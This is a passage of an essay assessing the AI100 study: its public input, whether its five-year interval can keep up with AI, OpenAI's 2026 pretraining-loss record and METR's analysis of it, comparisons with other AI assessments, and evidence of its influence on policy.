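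AI100 has looked for scholars who study the people AI affects. The Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin assistant professor appointed to expert panel on artificial intelligence* announced the appointment of Samantha Shorey, who had written an essay on AI and essential workers. She argued that these workers are the most likely to have to manage AI's early failures and to lose their jobs once it works. Stone called the issues she raised crucial for the 2026 report. A researcher who has interviewed many cleaners may represent their problems better than one cleaner could, but she still chooses which problems to raise, and the cleaners can't correct her draft.

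Public opinion can also move quickly between reports. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* cites a Gallup poll of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, taken in February and March 2026. In a year, the share excited about AI had fallen from 36% to 22%, and the share angry about it had risen from 22% to 31%. About half of this age group used AI daily or weekly, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason. A panel that hopes to calm people by correcting their misconceptions may find that many understand AI well enough and object to its effect on their job prospects.

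AI100 could put the non-technical questions to a randomly selected group of citizens, give them time to question the panel, and print their answers beside the experts'. Where the two groups disagreed, readers could see whether they differed about the facts or about what mattered. This process would cost more than a poll, but the citizens would have to give reasons and hear replies.

Some people have gained a say in AI without a panel's help. Constantin notes that in the week before the 2026 report came out, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes can stop a data centre from being built, but they don't let voters influence how a company trains its models or where it sells them.

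## Is a report every five years fast enough to guide policy?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after AI100's second report and four years before its third. In those four years, the European Union finished negotiating its AI Act, governments held their first summit on AI safety, and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. Officials who wanted AI100's view of these developments had only its 2021 report, which was written before them.

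The founders had to hurry the first panel, an early sign that AI might advance too fast for their timetable, but they kept the five-year interval. A later committee could shorten it, since Grosz and Stone wrote that panels would "typically" meet every five years.

If questions about AI reach officials at a steady rate, the latest AI100 report will be two and a half years old on average when they consult it. Some of its evidence will be older, because a panel takes about a year to write each report. An annual report would be six months old on average.

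In a passage that Constantin quotes, the 2026 panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." That is honest, but a civil servant also needs to know which findings will go out of date first. For example, the panel found that fake images, audio and video have ended the assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy. That finding should hold for decades, while one about how companies build their best models may last only months.

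### Is scaling running out?

New evidence on one of the panel's technical findings appeared within two weeks. In its report of 10 November 2026, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but wrote that it was running into limits because new high-quality data were getting scarce and computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. According to Constantin, the panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

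On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that developers kept out of its training.

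Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

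If the model gave each correct token a probability of 25%, the loss would be 1.39. At 50%, it would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 4 in the first case, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and 2 in the second.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since, by 0.156 a year. Perplexity improved by roughly 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

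This was surprising because each tenfold increase in computing power tends to reduce loss by less than the one before. If computing power grows steadily, loss should therefore fall more slowly over time.

### Does the loss record contradict the panel?

The loss chart doesn't directly test the panel's claim, because the claim was about the causes of progress and loss measures the result. Loss falls when a developer uses more computing power, better data or a better training method. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation in place of dates, which would help to separate these causes. If newer models did much better for the same computation, that would fit the panel's expectation of smarter algorithms. If OpenAI had simply made its training runs much larger, the limits on computing power would look less binding than the panel thought.

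Both may have happened. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then used its spare computing power for a series of larger runs.

If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than the rate in the final nine months. METR's fitted rates give a total fall of about 0.19 over four years, made up of a little over three slow years and nine fast months. That averages just under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow rate, whereas the fast rate is about seven times the slow rate.

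Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article with a human reviewer, reports this view and gives METR's range for OpenAI's speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

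The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI tested its models on a small sample and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the flat years may look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

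The panel's point about reasoning holds up better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Mowshowitz concludes from the record that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. The panel therefore described those years well, but published this description nine months after METR's estimated turning point.

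It isn't clear yet how much the turning point matters to people who use the models. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

This evidence is consistent with the panel's takeaway, which allowed for better algorithms, but not with the simplified version many readers saw. Constantin's headline was that scaling "is running out of road". A legislator who read only that might have concluded that pretraining would bring little further improvement, and put off preparing for much stronger models.

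### Would a faster report have done better?

An annual panel that reported on 10 November would have missed OpenAI's data too. Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely share such figures, so in this case secrecy was a bigger obstacle than the five-year interval. But an annual panel could correct itself in 2027, while AI100's next report isn't due until 2031. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. If it does, the 2026 account of scaling would go uncorrected for about four years.

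The policy debate has also moved much faster than AI100 can. Pachocki published the loss record partly to propose common limits, under which each company would promise not to train past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. METR analysed the data within two days. Kaplan replied within two weeks, agreeing that companies need shared measures but listing drawbacks of using loss as one. For example, companies limited in pretraining would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A panel that meets every five years can't contribute to an exchange like this while it is happening, though the 2031 panel could judge whether any limits worked.

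A slow report has a different use, which is to show what lasted. A callout in the first report, from 2016, reads, "Each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction." General-purpose models made that claim obsolete well before the third report. But the same panel's recommendation that governments at every level gain a much better understanding of AI still holds.

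Many policies also take years to make. A court system rewriting its rules on photographic evidence, or a ministry redesigning a school curriculum, gains little from monthly news about AI models. It needs to know which changes are permanent, and that is easier to judge with five years of hindsight.

The workload is a better argument for the five-year interval than hindsight, because an annual panel could also look back five years. Senior researchers may agree to give up part of one year, but few would do it every year, so an annual AI100 would probably need permanent staff or produce less thorough reports.

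### The AI Index

AI100 addressed the gap between its reports with the AI Index, whose first annual report appeared in December 2017, 15 months after the first panel's. Grosz and Stone described the Index as a complement to the five-yearly studies and expected it to run a blog as well. The Index is now a separate initiative at Stanford HAI. Its ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has chapters on topics including research, the economy, medicine and public opinion.

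Annual data show changes that a report every five years would miss. The web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes results from OSWorld, a test in which AI systems operate a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people. Reports five years apart would show that AI had learned to use computers, but not that most of the improvement took about a year.

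But the Index fills only part of the gap. Its stated mission is to supply data, while AI100's panels also judge what the data mean and what governments should do about them. The Index also depends on what companies disclose, and nobody outside OpenAI could have charted the company's loss before November.

Annual publication does not guarantee foresight either. Ray Perrault, who has co-chaired the Index's steering committee since 2017, told his employer, the research institute SRI, that the recent pace of change "isn't something we could have anticipated".

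### Other assessments

When AI100 began, no international body assessed AI regularly for governments, but at least two now do. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which issued a preliminary report in July 2026.

| | How often | Who writes it | Mandate | Link to governments |
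|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Every five years | A new panel of 12 to 17 experts each time | Assess AI and its effects on society, and make recommendations | None formal; the committee takes findings to officials |
| AI Index | Every year | A steering committee and staff at Stanford HAI | Collect and present data on AI | None formal |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About every year, with shorter updates between | Over 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | Summarise evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers |
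| UN panel | Every year, with briefs on particular themes | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, without prescribing policies | Reports to UN member states |

Both government-backed assessments can publish corrections sooner than AI100. The UN panel plans to update its preliminary report through the year and to publish briefs as developments arise. AI100 could easily do the same, because its Standing Committee, unlike its panels, continues between reports. A two-page note on the loss record, with the 2026 panel's comments, would have helped readers of the takeaway on scaling.

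Government backing also limits what a report can recommend. The UN panel describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and the *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar rule. AI100's panels can tell governments what to do, and they need to do so to answer one of the standing questions. AI100 is therefore freer to make recommendations, though it has less assurance that anyone with power will listen. Now that others survey the evidence every year, its recommendations are harder to replace than its description of the technology.

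### Have the reports influenced policy?

Evidence of influence can mean three different things. An official may cite a report, perhaps to support a decision already made. Officials may consult its authors, which at least gives them a chance to change someone's mind. Or the report may lead a government to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. AI100's theory of change depends on the third, which is also the hardest to demonstrate.

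Most of the published evidence concerns the 2016 report and comes from Grosz and Stone, who had an interest in its success. They list coverage in the *New York Times* and on the BBC, requests to translate the report, invitations to organise workshops for governments and scientific bodies, and use in university AI courses, all of which are signs that people read it. Its use in teaching may matter most in the long run, since some of those students now work in companies and ministries, but nobody has measured the effect.

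Their strongest claim is that the AI100 report "helped shape" a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and the reports that followed. The finished report can't have shaped the workshops, because they took place between May and July 2016 and AI100 didn't publish until 1 September, though panellists may have influenced them in person or by sharing drafts. The AI100 report could have influenced the White House report on the future of AI, issued on 12 October, but the administration then had only about three months left in office.

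The people involved also had close ties. Terah Lyons, who co-wrote the White House's announcement of its report, later joined the AI Index's steering committee and AI100's 2021 panel. Such ties make it likely that officials knew about AI100's work, but they also make it harder to tell whether a document changed anyone's mind or whether people who already talked to each other had reached similar views.

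Grosz and Stone's other example is from Finland. In February 2017 the prime minister invited Stone to speak at his announcement of a national AI strategy. Finland had evidently decided to have a strategy before Stone spoke, so the invitation is better evidence of the report's prestige than of its effect on that decision. The report may have affected what the Finns later put into the strategy.

The second report's timing was less fortunate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before the report came out. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, largely in response to systems released after the report. The 2021 panel's discussion of GPT-3 could still have helped them, but it predated ChatGPT and so couldn't cover how people would use it.

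The 2026 report is too new to have changed much. The Next Web, AIhub and the *Financial Times* have covered it, but press coverage isn't evidence of an effect on policy.

Researchers could test AI100's influence by following a distinctive recommendation through later drafts of laws and asking the drafters where they got it. The 2016 panel's call for AI systems to be open to reverse engineering would suit this test better than its call for more expertise in government. So many other groups have called for more government expertise that nobody could trace the idea to AI100.
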